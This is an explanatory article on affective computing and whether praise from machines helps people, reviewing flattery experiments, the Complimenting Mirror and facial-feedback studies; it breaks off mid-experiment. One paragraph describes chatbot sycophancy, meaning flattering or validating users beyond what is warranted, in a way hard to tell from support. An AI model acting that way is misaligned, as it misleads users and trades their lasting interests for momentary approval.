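# Affective computing for well-being: does positive feedback from machines help or harm people?

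## What is affective technology, and what would count as a benefit?

A visitor to the architecture museum in Augsburg, Germany, stops in front of a mirror fitted with a camera, a screen and speakers, and a synthetic voice says, "You look elegant."

Aslan, Neu and colleagues (2023) built the mirror described in *How to Compliment a Human* to lift people's feelings as they judge their own looks. It is an example of affective technology, which means any device or program designed to read or change how its user feels. *Affective User Interfaces*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Salah and El Ali, gives other examples, including a robot seal that moves and makes noises when an older person strokes it, and car systems that play calming music to an angry driver. Affective computing, the field behind these technologies, is the study and building of systems that detect, respond to, simulate or influence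 human emotion.

Much of this technology gives positive feedback, meaning responses that praise, approve of or side with the user, or show the user as happier. (Engineers use the phrase differently, for a loop that amplifies itself.) People disagree about whether such feedback has any benefit beyond the moment, partly because the evidence is uneven and partly because they mean different things by "benefit".

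### From affective computing to positive computing

Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in 1995. *Affective Computing*, her technical report of that year, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In a memoir of the same title, Picard (2010) recalled sending the text to a journal with a tradition of printing bold ideas. The journal rejected it, one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine, and it remained a technical report.

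Picard based her case more on neurology than on kindness to users. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had studied patients with frontal-lobe damage who had an impaired ability to feel and spent far too long on decisions that other people make easily. Picard argued that if human reasoning depends on emotion, a machine that works with people should at least detect emotion. One of her scenarios was a computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's face as well as the playing. It offers harder exercises when the pupil is pleased and doing well. When it detects frustration and many errors, it slows down and gives encouraging suggestions. This is already positive feedback from a machine, but the encouragement depends on how the pupil is doing and is meant to help the pupil learn the piano.

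Two years later, *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997) kept the definition but added a word, so that the field covered computing that "deliberately influences" emotions. Adding "deliberately" excludes accidental influence, such as when a computer crashes and loses an afternoon's work. Picard also chose not to cover how people feel about their computers and why those feelings change.

Donald Norman took up a similar topic in *Emotional Design* (2003), a book about everyday objects. He distinguished three levels at which people respond to a product. The visceral level is the immediate reaction to how it looks, sounds and feels. The behavioural level concerns how well it works and whether it is annoying to use. At the reflective level, people consider what the product means to them and what owning it says about who they are. The book's cover shows an example, Philippe Starck's Juicy Salif lemon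 squeezer. A person can love how it looks, find it frustrating to use, and still keep it on display for visitors. Responses to a talking mirror can also differ between levels. A person may smile as soon as the mirror speaks, then wonder what a compliment from a computer is worth.

Norman still focused mostly on the relation between a person and a product. In *Positive Design*, Desmet and Pohlmeyer (2013) focused on the person's life. They proposed that designers aim from the start for human flourishing, and they named three ingredients: pleasure, or enjoyment of the moment; personal significance, which comes from progress towards one's own goals; and virtue, which means behaving well by a standard that does not depend on what one enjoys or wants. They illustrate the difference with a student who has an exam on Monday. Going to the beach gives him pleasure at the expense of his goals. Taking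 his books along serves both. If he goes to the beach without studying and then cheats, he enjoys himself and passes the exam, but he acts dishonestly.

Desmet and Pohlmeyer are a little unclear about how strict their scheme is. They write that a product that produces pleasure counts as positive design only if it also addresses significance and virtue, but a few lines later they accept products that merely do no damage to the ingredients they don't address. A mirror that compliments its user probably fails the stricter test but may pass the looser one. Desmet and Pohlmeyer are firmer that a person cannot flourish passively, and that lasting happiness does not come from a soda, a luxury car or a sexy dress, however good these feel at the time. This makes it harder to argue that compliments help people flourish, since receiving one takes no effort.

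The computing branch of this work is called positive computing. Rafael Calvo, an engineer, and Dorian Peters, a designer, set it out in their book *Positive Computing* (2014). According to Aslan and colleagues, Calvo and Peters build on affective computing and user-experience research to develop a practice of designing technology directly for well-being. The factors they wanted designers to support include engagement, self-awareness, compassion and altruism, as well as positive emotions. Their website, Positive Computing, offers designers a framework of six levels at which a technology can affect well-being: adoption, interface, task, behaviour, life and society. The levels help separate claims about different kinds of effect. For example, an app can do well at the interface level by making someone smile at the screen, yet do badly at improving their life.

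Positive computing relies on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. They hold that people everywhere have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting from one's own will and not under pressure. Competence is the sense of being effective and getting better at things. Relatedness is the sense of connection with other people. Designers like the theory because each need is well defined, can be measured, and translates into design advice. Designers can support autonomy by giving people real options and reasons and by avoiding controlling language. They can support competence by setting challenges at the right level and providing positive feedback. They can support relatedness by making room for responsive contact with others and not disrupting existing relationships.

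The theory therefore includes positive feedback under competence, but the feedback seems to belong there because it carries information. The piano pupil learns something about their playing from "You held the tempo this time," but nothing from a program that approves of every performance, even if the approval is pleasant to hear.

### Four kinds of positive feedback

Experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, which Picard drew on in 1995, are one reason to expect that approval from a machine might affect people. The researchers reran classic studies of how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people, and repeatedly found that the original results held. If people respond socially to computers without meaning to, feedback from a computer can affect them in some of the same ways as feedback from a friend, though these ways differ from one kind of feedback to another.

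**Spoken praise**, if it works, does so through the meaning of the words. A compliment gives a person credit for something that speaker and hearer both value. Aslan and colleagues chose a mirror because people in front of one are already judging themselves, so a kind word can turn their attention from a flaw to a merit. The hope is that praise will improve mood now and, with repetition, self-image, meaning how a person sees and values their own looks, abilities and character. When the compliment comes from another person, agreeing with it risks looking boastful, so the receiver feels under pressure to react properly. That pressure may be weaker when the compliment comes from a mirror, but the compliment may also count for less.

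**Altered bodily signals** work mostly without words. The idea is that feelings partly follow the body, so a device can change a feeling by changing the body or what a person perceives of it. Aslan and colleagues cite Chris Kleinke and colleagues' argument that moving the smiling muscles is enough to cause a positive feeling, and that seeing oneself smile in a mirror strengthens it. The HappinessCounter applies this at home by encouraging people who live alone to smile to unlock a door and get at household items. Other devices guide the user's breathing to a calmer pace, play back a heartbeat, or show the user a face that smiles more than the real one. Some of these change the body itself, and others change only what the person perceives of it. The second approach may work because people perceive their own bodies imperfectly. In one virtual-reality study that Salah and El Ali describe, participants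 systematically underestimated their heart rates.

**Structured well-being programmes** are usually apps that lead a person through exercises over days or weeks, such as writing down reasons for gratitude, practising mindfulness or questioning a harsh thought. The feedback is the encouragement around the exercises, but the exercises themselves are supposed to provide most of the benefit. They can build habits that outlast the app, but only if people do them. Desmet and Pohlmeyer cite an experiment by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues in which activities meant to raise happiness did so, though the effect depended partly on whether participants wanted to become happier and put in the effort. They add that people at home, unlike study participants, have no instructions to follow.

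**Conversation that supports or agrees** comes from chatbots. Current chatbots run on large language models and can talk about almost anything, while earlier conversational programs could handle only the narrow subject they were trained on. A person can describe a bad day or a quarrel at any hour and get an attentive reply within seconds. The proposed benefit, which is close to relatedness, is that the person feels heard, calms down and perhaps thinks more clearly. But support doesn't require agreement, since a friend may comfort someone and still tell them that they were in the wrong. A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates the user more than is warranted, and in the short run the user may have trouble telling this from support.

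A commercial incentive complicates all four kinds. Salah and El Ali cite 1990s work by Byron Reeves and Nass, who found that people see an interface as more intelligent and likeable when it makes them feel better. Companies therefore have a reason to build pleasant feedback into a product whether or not it does customers lasting good, and customers' liking for the product is poor evidence of lasting benefit.

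### What "benefit" can mean

The easiest benefit to look for is better momentary mood, which is how a person feels during or just after an interaction. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel. A common questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, has people rate ten positive and ten negative feelings from 1 to 5, and totals each set separately. The positive items include "excited", "proud" and "strong" but neither "calm" nor "content", so a breathing device that leaves its user pleasantly relaxed could fail to raise the positive score. The benefit would then appear only as lower ratings for negative items such as "nervous" and "jittery".

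A different claim is that the feedback raises self-esteem, a person's overall evaluation of their own worth. Psychologists measure self-esteem both as a stable trait and as a passing state. A compliment might raise the state for an afternoon and leave the trait unchanged, so measuring self-esteem only that afternoon cannot show whether the trait improved. Mood can also improve without self-esteem rising, as when someone laughs at a talking mirror but thinks no better of their own face.

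A larger benefit would be lasting well-being, meaning how a person's life goes, and how they feel about it, over weeks, months or years. Desmet and Pohlmeyer note that the day-to-day balance of good and bad feelings substantially influences overall subjective well-being, so small daily lifts could add up if they are reliable. But if the tenth compliment does less than the first, or if comfort from a machine replaces something that would have helped more, the overall effect may be zero or negative.

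Finally, a person's life could get better or worse by some standard other than how they feel about it. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

- On a **hedonist** account, only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter in the end. A false compliment that pleases someone and has no bad consequences is good for them, full stop.
- On a **desire-based** account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if they were well informed. Someone who wants to look elegant gains nothing, on this view, from merely being told so.
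- On an **objective-list** account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and good character. If self-knowledge is on the list, flattery can cost a person something even when they never find out.

The ingredients of positive design follow these accounts fairly closely, and Desmet and Pohlmeyer acknowledge drawing loosely on Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose 1984 book made the threefold division standard. They call their subject "subjective well-being", yet they define virtue as independent of what a person enjoys or strives for, so it looks much like an item on an objective list. They concede that positive design is not value-free. They also mention Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a wonderful but unreal life, as a reason to think authenticity matters.

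The choice between the accounts affects which results count as benefits. Suppose a chatbot's users report feeling better after a month and also see their friends less. A hedonist would judge the chatbot mostly by the first finding, unless the lost friendships lead to unhappiness later. Someone who includes friendship on their list of what makes a life go well would also want to know how much less the users see their friends.

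### Reading the evidence

Most people who try a mood-lifting device do so when their mood could be better, and low moods often lift without help. A study therefore needs a **control group** of similar people who do not get the feedback being tested. A good experiment assigns people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. If the control group is put on a waiting list and gets nothing, any effects of attention and hope are counted as benefits of the app. A fair test of a mirror that gives compliments would have the control group use the same mirror but hear a neutral remark, since people may well smile at any mirror that talks.

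**Effect size** expresses how far apart the groups end up. The usual measure, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread:

d = (average with feedback − average without) ÷ standard deviation

If scores on a mood scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and the group with feedback ends 2 points higher than the control group, d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. A gap of 5 points gives 0.5, or medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average person in the feedback group above about 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if feedback had no effect. An effect of 0.5 puts that person above about 69 per cent. Many papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

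**Attrition** is the loss of participants or users before a study or programme ends. It can inflate the measured benefit when the people who improve are more likely to stay. Suppose 100 people start using an app. Seventy don't improve and quit, while 30 improve by 5 points and finish. The average gain is 5 points among those who finished, but 1.5 among everyone who started. Both averages are correct, but only the second is the gain a new user can expect on average.

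A **follow-up** is a measurement taken some time after the programme or the first round of testing has ended. Without one, a study provides evidence about momentary mood but little about lasting well-being. In 2013, Desmet and Pohlmeyer called for controlled studies over time that measure well-being before and after people use a design, because evidence on how design in general affects happiness was then largely missing. They also foresaw that if a product helps by leading someone to a good experience, the person may credit the experience and never think of the product. Better measurement will not entirely remove this difficulty.

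Time also matters because of the **novelty effect**, in which people respond to something partly because it is new. Salah and El Ali observe that many interactive artworks that respond to emotion cannot hold a visitor's attention once the novelty wears off. When people use a device only once, in a museum or a laboratory, researchers cannot tell how much of the response came from novelty.

The **tendency to please the experimenter** can also distort results. Participants often guess what a study is about and, without meaning to deceive, give the answers they think are wanted. Social desirability bias, a related habit, leads people to hold back feelings that don't fit the image they want to project. Both are hard to avoid here because participants can easily guess the purpose of a machine that gives compliments. Researchers can ask indirect questions, or watch what people do instead of asking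 how they feel. But behavior can be ambiguous too. Salah and El Ali point out that people smile to signal approval as well as when they are happy.

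## What happens when a machine pays a compliment?

Much of the research on computer praise goes back to *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997). In that study, 41 people played an animal guessing game with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback.

Miura and Nittono describe the game, which they later reran, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. After a wrong guess, the player typed in a new question to help the computer guess better in future. The compliments were about these questions, which suited the purpose because most people have little idea whether they are good at writing questions about animals.

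According to Miura and Nittono, praise and flattery differed only in the instructions players received. The researchers told one group that the computer's compliments had a basis and the other that they had none, so the second group knew that a bad question would earn the same compliments as a good one.

Afterwards the flattered players, who knew their praise was empty, reported a better mood than the players who got generic feedback and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Players who believed their praise was sincere gave similar answers.

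That last comparison is weak, though, because each group had only about 14 people. With groups that small, an experiment detects a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) only about a quarter of the time, so Fogg and Nass could have missed a moderate effect of sincerity. The difference between flattery and generic feedback, which they did detect, is better supported, but small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate its size.

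### Why an empty compliment might work

Nass argued that computers are social actors, meaning that people automatically apply to them the social rules they apply to each other, even while knowing they are machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that the brain evolved to treat anything that behaves socially as a person by default, because for nearly all of human history it was one. People can override this response by thinking about it, but that takes effort, and they tend not to when they are tired or busy. On this account, knowing that the compliments were empty made little difference to the flattered players because their pleasure did not depend on deliberate thought. Miura and Nittono cite older research that found a similar effect between people, in which flattery improved listeners' moods even when they knew it was wrong.

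The best-known evidence for the theory concerns politeness. A computer with a black-and-white screen taught 22 people some facts about Americans, tested them, and then displayed a message praising its own teaching. Half of them rated the teaching on the same computer and half on another computer across the room. Ratings on the same computer were higher for 20 of the 22 adjectives, much as people are kinder about a speech when the speaker asks for their opinion than when a pollster does. The participants used computers every day, and all of them denied that they would ever be polite to one. They also denied having thought about the programmer, which makes it less likely that their politeness was meant for a person.

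If Reeves and Nass are right, anyone who studies friendly machines has a problem, because people will give some of the good ratings out of politeness. They therefore advise product testers not to let a computer ask for opinions about itself. They add that users will also be polite to an interviewer who has helped them with the product.

### Praise at face value

A compliment from a person can reveal that they have a low opinion of the recipient's ability. An adult who is warmly applauded for adding seven and five may conclude that the audience expected very little. Criticism can imply confidence in someone's ability, since a teacher who is annoyed when a pupil fails a hard problem must have thought the pupil could solve it. Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues reported this paradoxical pattern among people in 1986.

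In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated the experiment with a computer as the evaluator. Participants responded to its praise and blame, but they took the feedback at "face value" and seemed unwilling to look for intentions behind it. Mishra recalls in a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, that people simply preferred praise, even for trivial successes on easy tasks.

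Mishra sees the result as support for the social-actor theory, because people reacted to a computer's approval at all. But the result seems to be evidence against the stronger claim that people react to a computer as they would to a person. If people don't wonder why a machine is being nice, its praise may be pleasant in situations where the same words from a colleague would sting, but they also learn less from it.

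In *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), 134 participants received either praise or criticism from a computer, spoken or in text. Those who read criticism on the screen were more motivated, remembered more and rated their own ability higher than those who were praised. They also judged the computer to be more intelligent. Only the text criticism had these effects, which research on human conversation had predicted. Perhaps participants read a high expectation into the criticism, or perhaps it only made them concentrate.

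### Do people still respond this way?

Attempts to repeat the flattery experiment have had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner (2005) summarise one that they ran with a colleague in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*. Only people with a lot of computer experience responded to the computer's flattery as people do to flattery from humans. They tended to believe the computer, felt better, and judged its performance more favourably. Most of the computer users the researchers had asked beforehand expected experienced people to be the least susceptible.

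Miura and Nittono's rerun used the animal game with 60 students, ten of whom they dropped for extreme answers. They told everyone that the computer's comments were random. Players who got mostly kind comments were calmer than players who got none, averaging 8.6 against 7.3 on a scale from 3 to 12. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule could easily miss a benefit like this. Any gain in lively positive feelings was too small to distinguish from chance. The kind comments did not raise players' momentary self-esteem, lead them to volunteer for more data entry when the computer asked, or make them like the computer more, although mostly critical comments made players like it less.

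In an earlier quiz experiment with 72 students, Miura and Nittono found that praise could backfire. Students who were praised rated the computer lower on qualities such as responsibility and good sense than students who received no comments. Some found the praise hard to believe or annoying, and the researchers suspect that these students took it as sarcasm.

Praise can also affect how people perform. In *Two is better than one*, people improved more at a motor skill between practice sessions when two artificial agents praised them than when one did. The researchers measured performance, which participants cannot adjust out of politeness as easily as a rating.

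A replication has cast doubt on the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following its published script. The original comparison had ten people in each group. Those who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and those who used a different computer gave it 4.5. In the new study, both groups averaged 5.7.

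Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology while it is new, and that the response fades as the technology becomes ordinary. In the early 1990s, even people who used a computer every day mostly wrote documents and emails on it, and they had hardly ever seen one behave socially. Heyselaar also cites robot tutors, from which children at first learned more than from traditional teaching, though the advantage shrank after three weeks. The replication may instead have failed because people today assume that two computers in a laboratory share their data, so they might have been polite on both. Heyselaar tested politeness rather than flattery, so the effect of flattery could have survived. The result from Johnson and Gardner's team is also hard to reconcile with the novelty explanation, unless their experienced users knew computers well but had seldom used one that paid compliments.

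The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies comparing how people respond to a human and to an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, that performs equally well. People behaved less generously towards the agents (g = −0.65), liked them less (−0.35) and thought them less competent (−0.46). The largest gap was in how much agency, the capacity to act intentionally, people attributed to them (−0.71). But people disclosed about as much about themselves to agents as to humans and were about as satisfied with the interaction. There was no significant difference in how pleasant people felt either, though the evidence was too weak to rule out a modest disadvantage for machines.

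None of these comparisons isolates the effect of compliments, but they suggest that a machine's compliment may feel nearly as good as a person's yet carry less weight as a judgement, because people doubt that anything has judged them. The comparisons also come almost entirely from single sessions, and from machines older than today's chatbots. No study of generative AI met the inclusion criteria.

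Current chatbots could bring back the social response. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to them, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who turned to generative AI for emotional support, shows some sign of this. The chatbots often paid compliments, and many participants wrote that they felt comforted, reassured or motivated afterwards. But the compliments came mixed with sympathy and advice, so it is unclear how much of the comfort came from the compliments.

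### The Complimenting Mirror in the laboratory

The mirror that Aslan and colleagues built is a better test in one respect, because it did little except give compliments. They first shared an online survey through their own social networks. About 71 per cent of respondents were happy to get compliments from friends and family, 54 per cent from acquaintances and 42 per cent from strangers. Only about 9 per cent (three people out of 35) expected to enjoy a compliment from a mirror, and more than half expected not to.

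The next study took place in a laboratory and used hidden operators, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The operators sat in another room, watched each participant through the mirror's camera, and picked a compliment from a list or typed a new one. The words appeared on the glass while a synthetic female voice read them aloud. No participant suspected that a human was involved. The paper lists 24 participants in its abstract but 26 in its body. The operators delivered 96 compliments, four per person, which matches the count of 24.

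Each participant received one compliment of each of four types, in varying order:

- **personal and earnest**, such as "Your blonde hair is wonderful";
- **general and earnest**, such as "Wow, you look really good";
- **personal and humorous**, such as "Holy cow, your glasses are looking great!";
- **general and humorous**, such as "Your smile shines brighter than the sun."

After each compliment, participants rated their agreement with 11 statements about it. They liked the general, earnest compliments best. They found the personal, humorous ones the most entertaining, but were less sure that these were well meant. They rated the personal, earnest ones the most accurate and the most trustworthy, although the difference in trust was clear only in comparison with the humorous types. The type of compliment had a barely significant effect on how much confidence people said it gave them, and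 no type clearly differed from another.

Aslan and colleagues conclude that personal, earnest compliments worked best, and they favoured these in the museum. This is a little odd, as participants had liked the general ones more. The choice makes sense if the aim is for people to believe the mirror, since the compliments that please people may differ from those that convince them. The researchers do worry that mixing types of compliment would undermine trust.

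The interviews suggest that people can enjoy a compliment without believing it, which is close to what Fogg and Nass found. One participant was told that their eyes were more beautiful than the sea. They found the comparison strange and didn't believe it, but smiled anyway. Another was interested that the mirror had detected their glasses, but didn't value the compliment much because they thought a computer cannot make subjective judgements about beauty.

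At the end of the session, ten participants said they felt better, and one said they felt a bit more self-confident. Another felt "somewhat alienated". But when asked in a questionnaire whether compliments from such a mirror would boost their confidence, participants were on average neutral to sceptical. The researchers had hoped the mirror would empower participants, but participants disagreed that it did. They also thought the experience felt like dealing with a computer, although people had chosen every word.

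### The mirror in the museum

For the exhibition, software replaced the operators. Every five seconds, the system sent a camera frame to a commercial image-recognition service, which could detect hair colour, gender, beards, glasses and smiles. A set of rules then selected a matching compliment. The mirror ran for a month, and the researchers were there only on the opening day.

They coded the expressions of visitors in 105 videos:

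| Expression | Before the compliment | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62 | 26 | 20 |
| Sceptical | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Smiling or laughing | 22 | 36 | 61 |

The columns do not add up to 105, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers count 75 positive reactions at the end. They may be including pleasant expressions that fall short of a smile. The 61 could include visitors who arrived smiling. If all 22 of those kept smiling, 39 of the other 83 started to, a little under half. Even on this cautious count, that is a large change for a few seconds of synthetic speech. In the laboratory, positive expressions had risen from 13 to 60 per cent of participants.

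Of the 71 visitors who filled in a questionnaire, nearly 80 per cent called the interaction positive and the rest called it neutral. Reeves and Nass's warning about politeness applies here, since people may not want to disappoint a team that has just shown them its invention. Some visitors also declined to fill in the form, and they may have enjoyed the mirror less.

Politeness is harder to use as an explanation for how long people stayed. On the opening day, with a queue behind them, visitors stayed for an average of 2.7 compliments. On later days, when the researchers were away and there was less pressure to move on, the average was 6.8. People who are uncomfortable usually leave, so most visitors must have found the mirror at least interesting. Some of that interest was in how it worked. A few visitors showed it only their profile or their back to see whether it would comment. Two wondered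 whether it could also make negative remarks, which they thought would make it more credible.

Aslan and colleagues contrast this with the survey, in which few people had expected to enjoy a mirror's compliment. The contrast is suggestive, but the survey respondents and the mirror's users were different people. Word of the mirror had spread quickly at the opening, and those who queued for it presumably liked the idea.

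### Did the mirror improve anyone's well-being?

The researchers go further and describe their design goal as "confirmed". The goal was to improve psychological well-being by helping people appreciate their own bodies. They argue that most visitors were not smiling at first, that more than half were smiling or laughing afterwards, and that the muscle movements involved are key to improving well-being. The last claim relies on a disputed theory about smiling and happiness. Without that theory, the videos show visitors' expressions, and indicate their momentary mood to the extent that those expressions were sincere.

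Even the claim about mood is uncertain, because there was no silent or neutral mirror for comparison. Nearly all the laboratory participants said they liked that the mirror recognised details about them, so being noticed may have pleased them as much as being praised. A mirror that said "You are wearing glasses" would have helped to separate the two effects. The laboratory study compared compliments only with each other, so it provides decent evidence that wording affects how much people like and trust a compliment, but it cannot show how much better any compliment is than none.

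The researchers did not measure self-image in a way that could reveal a lasting change, and they did not follow up with participants. The closest they came was the laboratory question about confidence, which drew lukewarm answers. One participant suggested that the mirror would be good for someone insecure about their looks. That may be right, but everyone in the laboratory said they were fine with their reflection, so the study provides no evidence about such people. It is also unclear whether people would still smile after a month of mornings in front of the same mirror. A talking mirror is about as new to a museum visitor today as a computer that praised its own teaching was in the early 1990s, and Heyselaar's result suggests that such reactions can wear off. One visitor wanted more variety after only a few compliments, saying "it was all about my hair".

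The mirror complimented another visitor, a balding man, on his beautiful black hair in public. The software had chosen the compliment by hair colour and did not take baldness into account. Aslan and colleagues point out that the remark would usually be sarcasm if a person made it. They do not report how the man took it, but they call it a potential humiliation and treat it as a more important problem than the mirror's repetitiveness. They think that testing the mirror on some older people would have prevented the remark, as their laboratory participants had an average age of about 22.

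## Can a device lift mood through a person's face or heartbeat?

Aslan and colleagues argued that their mirror improved well-being by making people smile. Their reasoning goes back to the psychologist and philosopher William James, who proposed in 1884 that the body reacts first and that emotion is the experience of that reaction. He wrote that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion" (quoted in Liang, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2020, *What “Tears” Remind Us of*). On this view, people feel happy because they smile, although most people assume the reverse.

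If James was even partly right, a device could lift mood through the body, and perhaps only through what people believe their body is doing. *Manipulation of an Emotional Experience by Real-time Deformed Facial Feedback* (Yoshida, Tanikawa and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1966 experiment by Stuart Valins in which men looked at pictures of women while listening to a recorded heartbeat they believed was their own. They rated a woman as more attractive when the recorded heartbeat was fast.

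Researchers have good evidence that bodily feedback can affect feelings, and a fair idea of how much smiling affects them. They know very little about whether any effect lasts beyond the session.

### Does smiling make people happier?

The facial feedback hypothesis holds that people's facial expressions influence the emotions they feel. It is hard to test, because anyone who is told to smile and then asked how happy they are can guess the expected answer. In 1988, the psychologist Fritz Strack and two colleagues avoided this problem by having participants rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. They told participants that the study was about how people with injuries do tasks with their mouths. Gripping the pen with the teeth pulls the face into something like a smile, while holding it with the lips prevents one. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants who held the pen with their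 teeth rated the cartoons' funniness at 5.14 on average, compared with 4.32 for those who held it with their lips.

In *Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016), 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and analysed results from 1,894 people. The average difference was 0.03 points, compared with 0.82 in the original, and the margin of error included zero. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction, about as many as would be expected by chance, and none found one as large as the original.

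Strack objected that the laboratories had changed too much. In *Turns Out, Faking a Smile Might Not Make You Happier After All*, he told Live Science he was unsure what they had learned, except that "the effect is not very strong". One change was a video camera used to check how people held the pen. According to Liang and colleagues, a later team ran the experiment with and without a camera and found the effect only without one. Perhaps people pay less attention to how they feel when they know they are on film. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* proposes instead that an audience strengthens the effect, and the 17 laboratories had kept contact with the experimenter to a minimum.

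The most informative test is *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022). Supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, agreed on the design in advance. They recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries, who took part online and believed the study was about movement and mental arithmetic. Each person held a happy expression and a neutral one for five seconds, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular muscles, and some held a pen in their mouths.

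The main analysis kept only 1,504 people, mostly because the researchers removed anyone who showed any sign of having guessed the purpose. On average, these people were 0.31 points happier after the happy expression, but the difference depended heavily on the task. To check whether holding a blank face had simply bored people, Coles and colleagues also compared the smile with an unrelated movement, such as tapping a leg, among people who had not seen any pleasant pictures during the task.

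| How people made the smile | Happiness compared with a neutral face | Happiness compared with an unrelated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a smiling actor | +0.49 | +0.48 |
| Moving particular muscles | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Holding a pen in the teeth | +0.04 | −0.15 |

The effect exists, at least for people who smile on purpose. The pen may have a very small effect too, since its result rose to 0.14 points when the researchers relaxed their rules about whom to include. The copying task is more relevant here because it is more like being asked to smile by a device.

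The effect is also small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the average difference of 0.31 points is an effect size of roughly 0.2. This is about the same as the effect of looking at mildly pleasant photographs, which some participants did during the task. Smiling had no detectable effect on anger or anxiety. The boost was larger among people who had some idea of the study's purpose, which suggests that expectation adds to it. Users of a smile-detecting appliance always know its purpose, so some of the boost they report will come from expectation.

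More recent experiments have not changed this picture much. In *Smile, You'll Feel Better* (Kravljaca and Stanley, 2024), young and older adults posed expressions on request, and both groups felt angrier and less happy while making an angry face. They knew what face they were making, so expectation may have contributed. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026), people with a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively than people with a pen between their lips did, but their ratings of neutral and angry faces were similar. A person could see a stranger as happier without feeling any happier themselves.

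### Appliances and cameras that ask for a smile

HappinessCounter applies facial feedback at home. Its best-known version is a refrigerator with a camera that recognises smiles. Sony CSL, the research laboratory behind it, says the door opens more smoothly if the person keeps smiling, and calls this a "design of inconvenience". The system counts smiles and rewards each one with a sound and a smiling icon. If the user goes too long without smiling, it shows a sad icon. Users can also share their smiling face with family online.

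Tsujita and Rekimoto designed the appliance in *Smiling Makes Us Happier* (2011) for people who have difficulty smiling or don't always notice when they are in low spirits. They tried it in two homes, one with a person living alone and one with a couple. They report that it improved users' moods and got family members talking, which improved their moods further.

Three people are too few to estimate the size of an effect. It is also hard to know what lifted the couple's mood, since a refrigerator that prompts people to smile also gives them something to talk and laugh about. Conversation may be the more promising way to lift mood, because the effect of a five-second smile is small and a daily joke with a partner could plausibly do more.

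*Mood Meter* (Hernandez, Hoque and colleagues, 2012) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. A team that included Picard put cameras and large displays at four busy places on the MIT campus for ten weeks. Passers-by saw themselves on the display with a cartoon face over their own, green and happy if they were smiling and yellow and neutral if not. A barometer showed the average smile of everyone in view. When it passed 50 per cent, each person got a cartoon bow tie, and members of a group often urged each other to smile to reach that level. A public website compared the four places.

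The researchers surveyed people after the exhibition and got 300 responses. Nearly everyone who answered the question said the display had made them smile at least a little, and about 76 per cent rated its effect on their mood as positive. Watching other people use it also cheered 65 per cent. One respondent met a stranger in a corridor at four in the morning, and the two tried to push the barometer to its maximum.

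These figures probably overstate the installation's benefits. People chose whether to answer the survey, and most said they were more inclined to interact when already in a good mood. The answers about mood ranged from "momentarily worse" to "momentarily better", so they describe only brief changes. The cameras ran for ten weeks, but nobody measured the same people's well-being at the start and the end.

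The smile counts followed life on campus, but they don't show whether the displays had any effect. Smiles were weakest in the working days before the doctoral thesis deadline and the last day of classes, and strongest the day after graduation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest repeating the study with the projectors off, which would provide a comparison.

The display had the opposite effect on a few people. One felt that it was "trying to force me to be happy, which pushed me toward being less happy". This is a risk for any device that requires people to smile, such as the refrigerator.

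### A mirror that smiles for the user

Incendiary Reflection changes the expression on a person's reflection without requiring them to smile. Yoshida and colleagues placed a camera on top of a display so that it worked like a mirror, and wrote software that alters the reflected face in real time. The software makes a smile by raising the corners of the mouth, the cheeks and the lower eyelids, and a sad face by lowering the corners of the mouth and reshaping the eyes and brows.

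In the main experiment, 21 people clicked on targets that appeared around their own reflection, so that they saw their face without studying it. Each did this three times, with a smiling, a sad and an unaltered reflection, in varying order, and then filled in the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. Yoshida and colleagues told them to keep their real faces still, so that any effect would come from what they saw rather than from moving their own muscles. Most did not notice the changes, but two women who had spent years putting on make-up at a mirror thought the eyebrows looked wrong. They laughed, and the researchers left out their results.

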